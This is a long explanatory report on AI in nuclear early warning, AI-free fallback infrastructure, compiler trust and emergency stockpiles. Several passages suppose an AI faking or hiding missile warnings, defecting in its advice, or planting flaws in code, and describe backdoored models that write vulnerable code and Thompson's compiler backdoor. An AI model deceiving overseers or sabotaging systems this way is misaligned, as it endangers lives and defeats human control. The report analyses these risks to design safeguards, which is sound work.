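Say that the odds of a real attack at a given moment, before any warning, are 1 to 100,000. Each sensor system gives evidence of strength 1,000, meaning that its alarm is 1,000 times as likely if there is an attack as if there isn't. If the two systems err independently, their strengths multiply:

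1/100,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 10

The odds are now 10 to 1 in favor of a real attack, or about 91%. But if one AI model interprets both sensors, the same flaw might produce both alarms. In the worst case the second alarm adds nothing:

1/100,000 × 1,000 = 1/100

The odds are then 1 to 100, or about 1%. In both cases, the president would hear that satellites and radar agree.

Even a little dependence between the two sensors removes most of the value of their agreement. If only one false alarm in ten comes from a flaw that affects both, the odds are about 10 to 1 against the attack being real.

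Deliberate deception is worse, because an AI faking an attack would make sure the sensors agreed. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the AI was doing this at that moment would cut the odds that the attack was real from 10 to 1 to about 5 to 1. Officers could rely on the double warning only if they knew the chance was far smaller than that, and nobody can currently verify an AI system to anything near that standard. The same AI could also hide a real attack by keeping both screens blank.

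### Could AI prevent false alarms?

There is a good case for using AI in early warning anyway. Faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms, and Agahi points out that AI could spot the unusual readings of a failing sensor. It could also compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* adds that faster processing could give leaders more time.

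Suppose AI makes each sensor's evidence ten times as strong, raising it from 1,000 to 10,000. The benefit depends on where the AI is used.

| Who interprets the sensors | Combined strength | Odds of a real attack if both give the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams without AI | 1,000,000 | 10 to 1 |
| One AI for both, no better than the teams | 1,000 | 1 to 100 |
| One AI for both, ten times better | 10,000 | 1 to 10 |
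| The better AI for one sensor, a team without AI for the other | 10,000,000 | 100 to 1 |

The two rows with one AI for both sensors assume that the sensors' errors are completely dependent, which is pessimistic because the sensors themselves still differ. Even so, a much better AI that handles both can leave the president worse informed than two mediocre systems that fail independently. Using AI for only one sensor gives the best result in the table and provides much of the benefit that supporters hope for.

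The tenfold improvement may also not hold in a crisis. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), the difference between peacetime and crisis data is one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. Developers can train a model on thousands of test launches and ordinary days, but nobody has recordings of a nuclear attack. A model could reliably dismiss sunlight on clouds and still misread a crisis in which both sides have moved their forces in unprecedented ways.

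### How language models behave in simulated crises

The largest recent test of what language models recommend in a nuclear crisis is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It gave eight models from American and Chinese developers 151 scenarios written by experts. It varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the model had to choose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

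The models chose nuclear use in less than 2% of these answers, but they often chose nuclear threats. The two nuclear options together made up 8% of answers for the least escalatory model, ERNIE, and 23% for the most escalatory, GLM. The average rate across models was 31% when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies.

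The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might remove the nuclear threat from the advice. But the most consistent model, Google's Gemini, chose nuclear use more often than any other.

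Kenneth Payne of King's College London got much more alarming results by having models lead opposing countries through long crises. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played more than 300 turns and all readily crossed nuclear thresholds. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) recounts that the models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations, a figure that made headlines. Under pressure they sometimes reduced the violence but never made concessions.

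Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the setup must explain much of the difference. A long game offers many chances to use a weapon, while each of Jensen's questions offers one. Payne's game also included random accidents that made a player's move more aggressive than intended, and the opponent couldn't tell they were accidents. A forum post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents could only escalate and began only once the game had reached nuclear levels, which would bias the results toward war.

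Work from 2024 found similar tendencies in older models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which eight AI "nations" chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and followed no predictable pattern. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive.

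These experiments don't show how a real command would behave with AI advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions, so nobody knows whether generals would have been calmer. Real advisers can ask for more information or propose talks with conditions attached, which the multiple-choice format ruled out. Small changes can also affect the results. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The experiments are good evidence against treating a model's advice as neutral or repeatable, but weak evidence that AI advice would cause a war. They also can't show what a defecting AI would do, because it would choose its advice to suit its own aims.

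### How readily people follow a machine

Bad advice is less dangerous if people reject it. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, only 59% of its users responded correctly, compared with 97% of students who had only the gauges. Users followed the aid's wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though reliable gauges contradicted them.

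Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran a more recent test with 558 people, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw images of a target, judged whether it was an enemy or a civilian, and then received an AI's assessment before deciding whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. The AI's assessments were random. When the AI's assessment differed from theirs, people reversed their initial judgment 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

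Researchers at the Wharton business school call a related habit "cognitive surrender." According to Defense One, they found that people who use language models check the results less and less, and rely on the AI even when they know it is wrong.

Missile-warning officers train for years and work in teams, unlike students and volunteers in a simulation, whose mistakes killed nobody. But officers may face stronger pressure to defer to the machine, because they have only minutes to decide and it may have a long record of being right. Petrov was skeptical of his warning system partly because it was new. An officer whose AI has correctly dismissed every false alarm for ten years will find it harder to doubt.

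### Protecting the decision

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposes keeping AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. This would stop an AI from sending an order itself, but not from misleading the person who sends it. The most direct remedy for that is a warning path without AI, which needs at least one set of sensors with its own conventional software and staff, all the way to the president's conference.

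The people on that path also have to work without seeing the AI's conclusion. If the radar team hears that the AI has found an attack, some of them may change their minds, as some of Holbrook's participants did, and the second warning would no longer be independent. The team should record its judgment and send it up before anyone tells it what the AI found. Keeping a separate team takes money and staff, and the team may miss things that AI would catch, but the AI path can still catch those.

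Rules on what advice may contain take less effort. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This disclosure might have prompted someone to check the report about the Chinese ship sooner. But it will be of little use if every report carries it, and some Pentagon staff must already run all their work through AI. A more useful label would identify which claims rest only on an AI's interpretation and where a person can find the original data.

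Kimball would go further and ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, including new ones during a war, which would keep it from drawing up the list of possible strikes. Slovic and Lin's experiment suggests that human planners need a rule too, such as presenting each strike alongside the option of not using nuclear weapons before comparing strikes with each other.

A fail-safe review could show whether anyone follows these rules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes such a review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental or unauthorized use. The United States conducted one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The group argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that engineers can test a system adequately and that it will then behave as designed.

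Reviewers can trace where a model gets its data and who reads its output, even though they can't certify that it is loyal. They could discover, for example, that the satellite and radar teams use the same AI model. An update could make that finding obsolete within weeks, so a review every few years isn't enough. The military would also need to report each new connection between AI and the warning system when it makes one.

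More time to decide would help against errors that all of these measures miss. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship because they had time to reread the intelligence. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. A president who didn't have to launch before the missiles landed could wait for evidence from outside the warning system, such as a phone call to a supposedly destroyed city.

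Even if a real attack destroyed its land-based missiles, the United States could retaliate with its submarines at sea. But Shanahan warns that AI might eventually let an adversary find those submarines reliably, and a president who believed this had happened would again feel pressure to launch on a warning.

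## Are fallbacks described as AI-free really free of AI?

A radar team that never sees an AI's conclusion may still be using software that an AI wrote. Similarly, no AI acts while the water works' crew falls back on running the pumps by hand, but in earlier years AI may have written code for a motor controller, helped design the chip inside it, drafted the manual and decided which spare parts to stock.

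### Error, tampering and dependence

AI could weaken the fallback by accident. If an AI coding assistant gets a valve's safe closing speed wrong in the fallback's code, and the AI that runs the main system makes the same mistake, either system could burst a water main. Engineers have a fair chance of finding such errors by testing, because nobody has tried to hide them.

Deliberate tampering is probably much rarer but harder to find, since a saboteur would choose a flaw that shows up only in an emergency.

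Even a fallback with no flaws can depend on AI for repairs and for supplies such as chlorine. If the only firm that services a controller from 1995 now uses a language model to diagnose faults, the crew can't get the controller repaired while AI is off. Inspecting the controller wouldn't reveal this dependence.

### AI in code and chips

Programmers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, submit changes as "pull requests", which others can review before accepting. AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of these in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. The figure is a share of pull requests, not of lines of code, and GitHub treats it as a minimum because it can't detect every agent.

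GitHub also hosts many hobby projects, and the share is lower in software that others rely on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traced to AI 17.2% of pull requests made in established projects between April and June. For critical open-source software, AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) put the share with an AI agent as co-author at 10% in May, up from 2% the previous October. The share is much higher at some companies. Google's chief executive said in April that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026).

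None of these figures is about pump controllers. The nearest evidence is a survey of people who develop embedded systems, the small computers inside devices such as medical equipment and industrial controls. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* reports that 83% had put AI-generated code into production, at least in limited cases, and that 96% were confident they could find vulnerabilities in such code with their existing tools. According to Landon (2025), *AI Is Accelerating Embedded Software Development, and Organizations Must Evolve Security Practices*, the security company RunSafe surveyed just over 200 people. RunSafe sells protection for such devices, so it has an interest in the subject. The 83% is a share of respondents, so it doesn't show how much of any device's code came from AI.

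Some AI tools now program industrial controllers directly. In April, Siemens (2026) began selling an agent that writes controller code, designs operators' screens and configures devices. More than 100 companies in 19 countries took part in the pilot. According to Siemens, the agent checks its own work before an engineer sees it. This may catch mistakes, but it wouldn't help if the agent itself were sabotaging the work.

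A controller with flawless code can still have a flawed chip. Engineers design every advanced chip with software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which together hold more than 85% of the market (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026, *EDA Market Primer*). Vasappanavara of Cadence writes that AI assists with over half of designs at 28 nanometers and below (2026, *How to Plan Agentic AI Deployment for Chip Design*). In July, all three companies presented agents that can work on a design for long periods by themselves (Burke, 2026, *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*). In June, however, most Cadence and Synopsys customers were still evaluating such agents, according to *Agentic EDA and the Next Revenue Layer in Chip Design* (Bajarin, 2026). Many industrial controllers use older chips with features much larger than 28 nanometers, so AI has probably influenced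 those chips less.

### AI in plans, spare parts and staffing

There is much less evidence about the rest of the fallback. Some companies use AI to write technical documents. ANDRITZ Metals, which builds metal-processing plants, uses the Siemens agent for documentation as well as code. Scientific Computing World's *Siemens expands industrial copilot with generative AI-powered maintenance* describes an AI maintenance product on the market but doesn't show how many utilities let AI schedule their repairs. Siemens also reports that new engineers at a company that builds car production lines learned its projects in days instead of weeks by asking the agent questions. Engineers who learn this way also learn any mistakes in the agent's answers.

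Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for emergency plans, spare-part orders or staff selection at utilities. AI probably plays some part in these tasks, since an office worker can draft an emergency plan with a chatbot and never mention it. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a study of British finance, Shelby (2026) observes that AI often enters a firm through a purchased product or one team's way of working, without anyone adding it to the list of what the firm's services depend on.

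AI could weaken a fallback without writing any code. An ordering program that predicts demand from past use might never restock seals for a pump that ran only twice last year. A hiring tool that favors software skills could leave the night shift with nobody who has ever turned a large valve.

Advice about when to switch over may matter most, because a fallback is useless if nobody starts it. If an AI monitors the main system, operators may wait for its alarm, much as a president may wait for an AI's nuclear warning. Shelby points out that a failing AI typically keeps answering on time and in the expected format while its answers get worse, so a monitor that checks only whether the system is running will miss the failure. Like the government guidance on AI in control systems, Shelby recommends deciding in advance what threshold should trigger the switch. The water works would have to check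 its AI against that threshold with instruments the AI doesn't control.

### Thompson's compiler

Even if the water works got the source code of its backup controller and an expert read every line, the controller could still contain hidden code. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" that a compiler, the program that turns source code into software a machine can run, can insert code that doesn't appear in the source.

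A program called a compiler translates the source code that people read into the binary that computers run, a string of ones and zeros that hardly anyone looks at. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how a compiler can add instructions to the binary that aren't in the source.

Thompson first altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password Thompson had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this. But programmers use the existing compiler to translate the next version, so Thompson added a second alteration, which recognized when the compiler was translating a compiler and inserted both alterations into the new one. Thompson could then translate the altered source once, keep the binary and delete the alterations from the source. After that, every new compiler would contain both alterations,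 though neither would appear in the source of the compiler or the login program.

Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you didn't totally create yourself, and that the same trick would work in other tools and even in a processor's built-in instructions. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) recounts that Thompson tried it on another group at Bell Labs. Thompson also altered the disassembler, which the group could have used to examine the binary. Wheeler writes that nobody ever detected the attack. *Trusting Trust*, by thaliaarchi, summarizes another account, in which somebody did detect it because a bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself.

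Thompson had to alter each tool separately. If one AI model writes a controller's code, maintains the compiler and reviews the result, it already has access to all of them.

Wheeler's reply is to check one compiler with another, an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. An engineer uses an unrelated compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The new binary will differ from the suspect one, but it should behave the same way if the source accurately describes the suspect compiler. The engineer then uses the new binary to translate the same source again. Programs that behave the same way produce the same output from the same input, so this final binary should match the suspect one bit for bit. If it doesn't, the suspect compiler may contain something hidden, or there may be an innocent cause, such as a compiler that writes the time of day into its output.

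If the binaries match, hidden code can have survived only if it also affected the unrelated compiler in the same way. That compiler can be slow and even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this result. Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small C compiler. The method shows only that the binary matches the source, so somebody still has to read the source. Engineers should ideally repeat the test for every version, because an attacker could put malicious code into one version's source and remove it from the next.

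No comparable test exists for an AI model. Its weights aren't compiled from readable source code that describes how it should behave, so engineers have nothing to check them against. Wheeler's method can verify the compiler that translates AI-written code, but not the AI that wrote the code.

### Do models plant flaws, and do reviewers catch them?

An AI coding assistant could also use a simpler method than Thompson's and put a flaw in the source code that reviewers might miss. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write secure code in most circumstances and vulnerable code in others, and standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behavior. *CyberDual* (2026) found that AI reviewers often missed flaws that other AI agents had planted in real software. In both studies people had set the models up to do harm, so the results are evidence of what models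 can do, but not of how often they would do it unprompted.

Accidental flaws are common in AI-generated code. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the security company Veracode tested code from more than 100 models, it passed security tests only 56% of the time, a rate that hadn't improved in a year. The frequency of these flaws also helps a saboteur, because a planted flaw can be mistaken for an accidental one.

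Human reviewers are struggling to keep up. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after they adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. That could just mean that reviewers were doing their job, but *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers in which incidents per change also grew, several times faster than productivity. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) covers a study that also concludes that verification hasn't kept pace. The 96% of embedded developers who trust their tools to find the flaws are probably overconfident.

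### Comparing the remedies

The waterworks can't check every line of code in every device, but it can choose among remedies at different costs, and most of them work better together.

| Remedy | Cost | Strength | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment from before a cut-off date | Low at first, then rising as parts run out | Keeps out nearly all AI-written code and AI-assisted chips | Later updates, replacement parts, old security holes |
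| Devices simple enough to test in every state | Low for pumps and valves, impractical for complex jobs | Finds errors and tampering alike | Wear or tampering after the test |
| Frozen designs | Moderate | Keep new flaws out | Flaws already in the design |
| Formal proof | High | Rules out software errors that testing would miss | A wrong specification, a faulty chip |
| Separate suppliers | Moderate to high | Make shared errors less likely | AI tools that the suppliers have in common |
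| Written record of AI use | Low | Shows engineers where to look | Anything suppliers don't know or won't disclose |

The end of 2020 would be a reasonable cut-off date for calling equipment AI-free, because AI coding assistants began to reach programmers in 2021. The date has to apply to a device's software and parts as well as its casing. A controller built in 2015 doesn't qualify if a technician updated its software last month. Wheeler recommends old compilers for a similar reason, since their developers are unlikely to have planted malicious code aimed at a program that didn't exist yet. But someone could have altered an old version found online, so Wheeler prefers protected copies of the original disks.

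Exhaustive testing is practical only for very simple devices. A relay circuit with ten on-off inputs and no memory has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states, and a technician who spends five seconds on each can test them all in under an hour and a half. Testing a circuit with 64 inputs would take almost 600,000 years, even at a million states per second. Memory makes exhaustive testing harder still, because a device that can count or keep time may pass every test today and behave differently months later.

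A utility that freezes a design can compare each new unit with one it trusts. *Mitigating Risks to Dependability from Vibe-Coding C for Embedded Systems* describes a way to detect changes in a device by measuring its power use, so that engineers don't have to rely on the device to report what it is running. But the utility has to accept known bugs or reopen the design to fix them.

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification in every case, including cases nobody would think to test. In 2009 Australian researchers completed one for the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years of work. AI can reduce that work, and nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small separate program checks each step. People still have to read the specification and make sure the device runs the proven program.

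A written record lets the water works spend its money on the parts that need it, though it doesn't remove any flaws. The water works has to start the record at purchase, because people can't reliably reconstruct it later. For March 2026, GitHub attributed 17% of pull requests to agents, while *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found traces of AI in only 6.7% of individual code changes in the projects it followed. The two counts measure different things, but *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) also concludes that a significant amount of agent activity goes undetected.

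Compiling the record takes more than one kind of expert. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that people building advanced AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

### Auditing one pumping station

In this invented example, the water works audits a station that its managers describe as hand-operated. The station has one pump and one tank, and in an emergency it must supply 2,400 cubic meters a day. The auditors check everything the crew would need, starting with the valve and ending with the written procedure.

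The valve is cast iron, dates from 1987 and opens with a handwheel. It passes once somebody has turned the handwheel all the way in both directions. The pump and motor are just as old and contain no electronics.

The hand switch closes the motor's circuit directly, but an overload relay sits between the switch and the motor and cuts the power if the motor draws too much current. In 2025 an electrician replaced the original relay with an electronic model, and the manufacturer can't say whether AI wrote any of its software. If that software cuts the power when it shouldn't, the hand switch can't start the pump. All six of the city's stations have the same model. An older type of relay uses a metal strip that bends as it heats up and opens the circuit. It is cheap, and a technician can test it by passing a known current through it, so the auditors have one fitted in every station.

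The chlorine pump also has a digital controller of unknown origin. Replacing it would be expensive, so the auditors leave it in place. They have the crew test the water by hand every hour and give the crew a simple manual dosing pump to use if the readings are wrong.

There are no spare seals for the main pump. The ordering software stopped buying them because the pump is rarely run by hand. Nobody tampered with anything, but the first leak could make the manual fallback unusable.

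The crew runs the pump for six hours a day, following a printed timetable that the AI scheduler produced. The timetable was based on the data sheet's figure of 400 cubic meters an hour. To check that figure, the auditors close the tank's outlet, run the pump for an hour and measure the water level with a stick. The tank's floor covers 1,000 square meters, so the level should rise by 40 centimeters, but it rises by only 30. The pump is worn and delivers 300 cubic meters an hour. In six hours it supplies 1,800 cubic meters, which is 600 less than the district needs each day. That shortfall would have emptied a full tank of 2,400 cubic meters in four days. To meet the district's need, the crew has to run the pump for eight hours a day.

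The auditors can't tell whether the scheduler shortened the timetable by mistake or on purpose. They can fix it without knowing, because the measurement would expose the problem either way.

The crew's two newest members learned the procedure from a course that a chatbot wrote, so the auditors have them run the station for a day with a colleague who learned it on the job. Finally, under the written procedure the crew switches to hand operation when the monitoring system reports a fault, so the switch depends on the AI. The auditors change the rule so that the crew switches if the mechanical gauge and the computer screen differ by more than 5% in two readings an hour apart, or if the shift supervisor orders it for any reason.

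### Does one overlooked part defeat the purpose?

A strict critic would say that the auditors should have replaced the chlorine controller too. If they had missed the overload relay, all their other work could have been useless, and they may have missed something else. A more relaxed critic would answer that the fallback can't be made completely free of AI, because AI has already been widely used in chip design and programming without reliable records. It also may not need to be, since the crew needs only enough water for the minimum service and can work around many faults.

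Which of them is right depends largely on whether the worry is error or sabotage. Suppose ten parts could each stop the pump, and each has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw. The chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If the auditors clear nine of the ten, the risk falls to 1%, so clearing only some of the parts is still well worth doing to guard against honest mistakes. But a saboteur would try to put the flaw in the part the auditors skip, and clearing the other nine might then achieve very little.

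But this kind of sabotage is hard to carry out. A planted flaw has to stay inactive through every test and then activate at the right moment, possibly in a device with no network connection to receive a signal. Wheeler notes that such attacks can fail or be exposed when circumstances change, but warns that an attacker can compensate by planting several. Testing the station with the main computers off, as they would be in a real emergency, makes it harder to design a flaw that activates only in the emergency.

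The relaxed critic seems right about most of the station. The crew could have noticed the water level falling in the tank and corrected the timetable within four days, so measuring the level regularly is enough protection there, whatever wrote the timetable. The strict critic is right about the overload relay, which could have stopped the pumps in all six stations at once. For a part like that, the water works should pay for a device simple enough to test completely.

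A power company can't always do the same. It can keep old mechanical relays on the lines it needs for a black start, but solar inverters don't work without software. It would have to rely on frozen designs or formal proof for the inverters, and keep enough hydroelectric or other conventional generation to supply its minimum service if they fail.

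## What supplies would a society need while AI is switched off?

A crew running pumps by hand will usually deliver less than people need, and stored goods have to cover the difference. Let D be essential demand and F the fallback's output, both as shares of normal use. An interruption of T days then needs a stock, measured in days of normal use, of

(D − F) × T

Suppose people can get by on 70% of the food they normally use, and farms, mills and trucks working without AI can supply 60%. The daily shortfall is 10% of normal use, so to last 90 days the country needs to store enough food for nine days of normal use.

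Because the formula subtracts one guess from another, a small error in either changes the answer a lot. If the fallback supplies 50% instead of 60%, the required stock doubles to 18 days. A slow start also increases it. If no goods move in the first week, that week uses up 4.9 days' worth, and the total rises from nine days to about 13.

The water works may receive no chlorine while AI is off (F = 0), because its supplier may be unable to operate without AI. The works normally uses 80 kilograms a day but needs only 20 for minimum service, so it needs a stock of 1.8 tons to last 90 days, which equals 22.5 days of normal use. If it uses liquid bleach, it also has to use and replace the stock regularly, because bleach loses strength within months.

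### Food and fuel

Finland stores enough grain and fuel to last for months. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Procurement of additional grain for emergency stockpiles completed* (2023) reports that new purchases raised the emergency grain stock from six months' worth to nine. The agency's *Topical questions and answers about security of supply* says that Finland must also hold enough fuel for five months of normal consumption, compared with the 90 days required of EU and International Energy Agency members. The state and the fuel companies share the task. *Finland has no shortage of fuels or grain* reports that the agency still had at least five months of fuel during the 2026 war in the Middle East.

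A society with nine months of grain still needs people to mill it, bake it and drive it to the shops. Ilomäki (2025) writes in *Finland is ready for the next crisis* that the country reserves fuel for farm machinery and food transport, and that mills and supermarket chains plan and practice together. Azernews describes a project to give selected shops backup generators. City residents should have such a shop within 50 kilometers, and rural residents within 150. Those are long trips for anyone short of gasoline, although some of the shops will sell it.

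A fallback can also raise demand for fuel. Emergency generators burn diesel on top of normal consumption, and so do the vehicles of crews who drive to substations to read meters. Essential demand for diesel may therefore fall much less than demand for other goods.

Households have to rely on their own supplies for the first few days. Swedish and Estonian authorities advise people to keep enough for a week, and Finnish authorities advise enough for three days. The Finnish National Rescue Association surveyed 1,000 people in each of five countries in 2024. Three in four Finns thought they could prepare food without electricity, but fewer than half had a battery-powered radio.

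### Medicines

Finland's reserves include several months of medicines, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness*. Finnish law requires manufacturers, importers and hospitals to hold three, six or ten months' supply, depending on the drug.

The formula doesn't work for supplies that spoil. Red blood cells keep for five or six weeks, and technetium-99m, which hospitals inject for heart and bone scans, loses half its radioactivity every six hours. Nobody can store 90 days of either, so the fallback has to produce everything patients need from the start, or doctors have to do without. Unopened insulin lasts a couple of years, but only in a refrigerator, so the supply still depends on AI if an AI controls the refrigerators.

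### Spare transformers

A society would need spare transformers. Switching off AI wouldn't damage any, but an AI that controlled the grid might destroy some before anyone stopped it, and running the grid slowly wouldn't make up for their loss.

Utilities have trouble stocking spare large transformers because each one is nearly custom-made. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026), a US Department of Energy slide deck, reports that about 1.3 transformers are made per design on average. At that rate, keeping one spare for every design would require about 77 spares for every 100 transformers in use. The largest weigh around 400 tons, so they are also slow to move.

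Jereza (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's Grid Supply Chain* that critical grid equipment takes two years or more to arrive, and that some transformers cost four to nine times as much as they did five years ago. The department plans to spend up to $375 million on the problem and hopes to shorten the wait by up to 10%, which would cut a 24-month wait to about 22 months.

The United States has no national transformer reserve. *Strategic Transformer Reserves*, a 2023 report by Congress's auditor, GAO, describes voluntary schemes in which utilities share spares, and the difficulties a federally owned reserve would face. In *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America's Power Grid*, Giamo (2026) objects that such schemes largely leave out cooperatives and publicly owned utilities. Giamo proposes using a government loan to finance a reserve that members could draw on for routine needs,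 as long as they replaced what they took. This turnover would keep the equipment from becoming obsolete. But because there are on average only 1.3 transformers per design, a shared reserve won't help many members until they agree on a few standard designs.

### Cash

Even a shop with full shelves needs a way to take payment. This would be harder in Sweden than in most countries because people there rarely use cash. In a September 2025 survey, only 5% of people had paid for their latest purchase in cash, according to SRF's *Läden in Schweden müssen wieder Bargeld annehmen*.

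*Payments Report 2026* (2026), from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, recommends keeping about 1,000 kronor in cash per adult at home. RTÉ reports that this sum (around €93) should cover a week of essential purchases. Just over 40% of households already had that much, according to Capital Business' *Sweden's central bank urges households to keep cash reserves amid global uncertainty* (2026). Since July 1, Swedish grocers and pharmacies have had to accept cash. SRF reports that the law exempts shops without staff and has no clear penalties. Some shops have already said they won't comply.

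Unlike grain, cash can be reused, so one week's supply could last through a 90-day interruption. The same notes can pay for groceries, then wages, then groceries again, provided somebody carries them from the shops back to employers. RTÉ reports that most Swedish bank branches no longer handle cash deposits, so notes might stop getting back to employers long before the country ran out of them.

Offline card payments would help in a short interruption. The terminal stores the purchase and sends it to the bank when the connection returns. An agreement on such purchases between Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, and payment companies was due to take effect on July 1. The Riksbank is also looking into an offline version of Swish, the Swedish mobile payment service. Offline card payments don't need AI, but somebody has to bear the loss when an account is empty, and the terminal's software has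 to be trustworthy.

### Hospitals working on paper

Ransomware attacks provide the best evidence of what happens to patients when a hospital goes back to paper. Criminals encrypt the hospital's computers, and the staff switch to handwritten charts and orders, usually without warning.

Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay matched ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 with the records of Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. Hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in the hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in those years.

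Patients at other hospitals suffer too. Christian Dameff and colleagues studied two emergency departments near the Scripps Health hospitals in San Diego during a cyberattack on Scripps in May 2021. The attack didn't reach those two departments, but their median wait rose from 21 minutes to 31, and the number of people who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled. If every hospital in a region had to work on paper at once, none of them could take the others' patients.

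In June 2024 criminals hacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several large London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. One of the hospital trusts later found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. Staff also had to use a slower fallback to match blood to patients, so they used more type O, which is safe for most people but doesn't keep for long. The national supply of type O ran low.

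A hospital that turned off only its AI would be better off than these hospitals, because it would still have its ordinary computer records. But if it suspected that the AI had altered those records, it would be in much the same position as the others. Regular printing offers some protection. If a 500-bed hospital printed four pages per patient every night, listing drugs, allergies and recent results, it would use 2,000 sheets, or four packs of paper, a night.

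No country seems to publish the size of any reserve of paper records. The closest thing to a standard comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals and in 2023 advised them to plan for four weeks or longer without critical technology. Four weeks is less than a third of the 90 days in the example.

### Feeding people if industry stops

In the most serious incidents, governments might have to cut electricity as well as AI, which would shrink harvests. Researchers studying this case have mostly considered solar storms, nuclear explosions in space and cyberattacks as possible causes, but *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) also lists AI.

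*Feeding Everyone* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2015), the best-known work in this field, covers disasters that block the sun. It proposes foods such as mushrooms and methane-fed bacteria, and assumes that most infrastructure, cooperation and trade survive. A year later, Denkenberger and Pearce joined a study of disasters that stop industry but leave sunlight unaffected.

That study, *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* by Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, bases its estimate of crop yields on historical ones. American wheat fields in 1860 produced about 70% less per hectare than the world average in 2000, and Japanese rice fields in 1870 about 40% less. The study estimates that yields would fall 60% from today's level. If people also halved the waste after harvest and stopped using edible crops for animal feed and biofuel, it estimates that farms could still meet 115% of human food needs.

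People would have to live on stored food until the first such harvest. Cole and colleagues estimated that the world has about 4.1 months of it at crisis levels of consumption, with 1.7 months in Africa and 9.7 in North America. Europe and Africa also couldn't grow enough for their populations, so 440 million people, 280 million of them from Europe, would have to move to other continents on sailing ships. The study suggests that extra food sources would probably make this migration unnecessary. It leaves out economics and politics, which is a large omission for a plan that might require moving so many people.

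*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) uses a statistical model instead of the historical comparison. It estimates from global farmland data how yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat depend on fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation, machinery and climate, then removes the industrial inputs. In the model, yields fell by 15% to 37% in the first year, while farmers rationed their stocks of these inputs, and by 35% to 48% once those ran out. The model leaves out improved crop varieties for lack of data, so it probably underestimates the loss.

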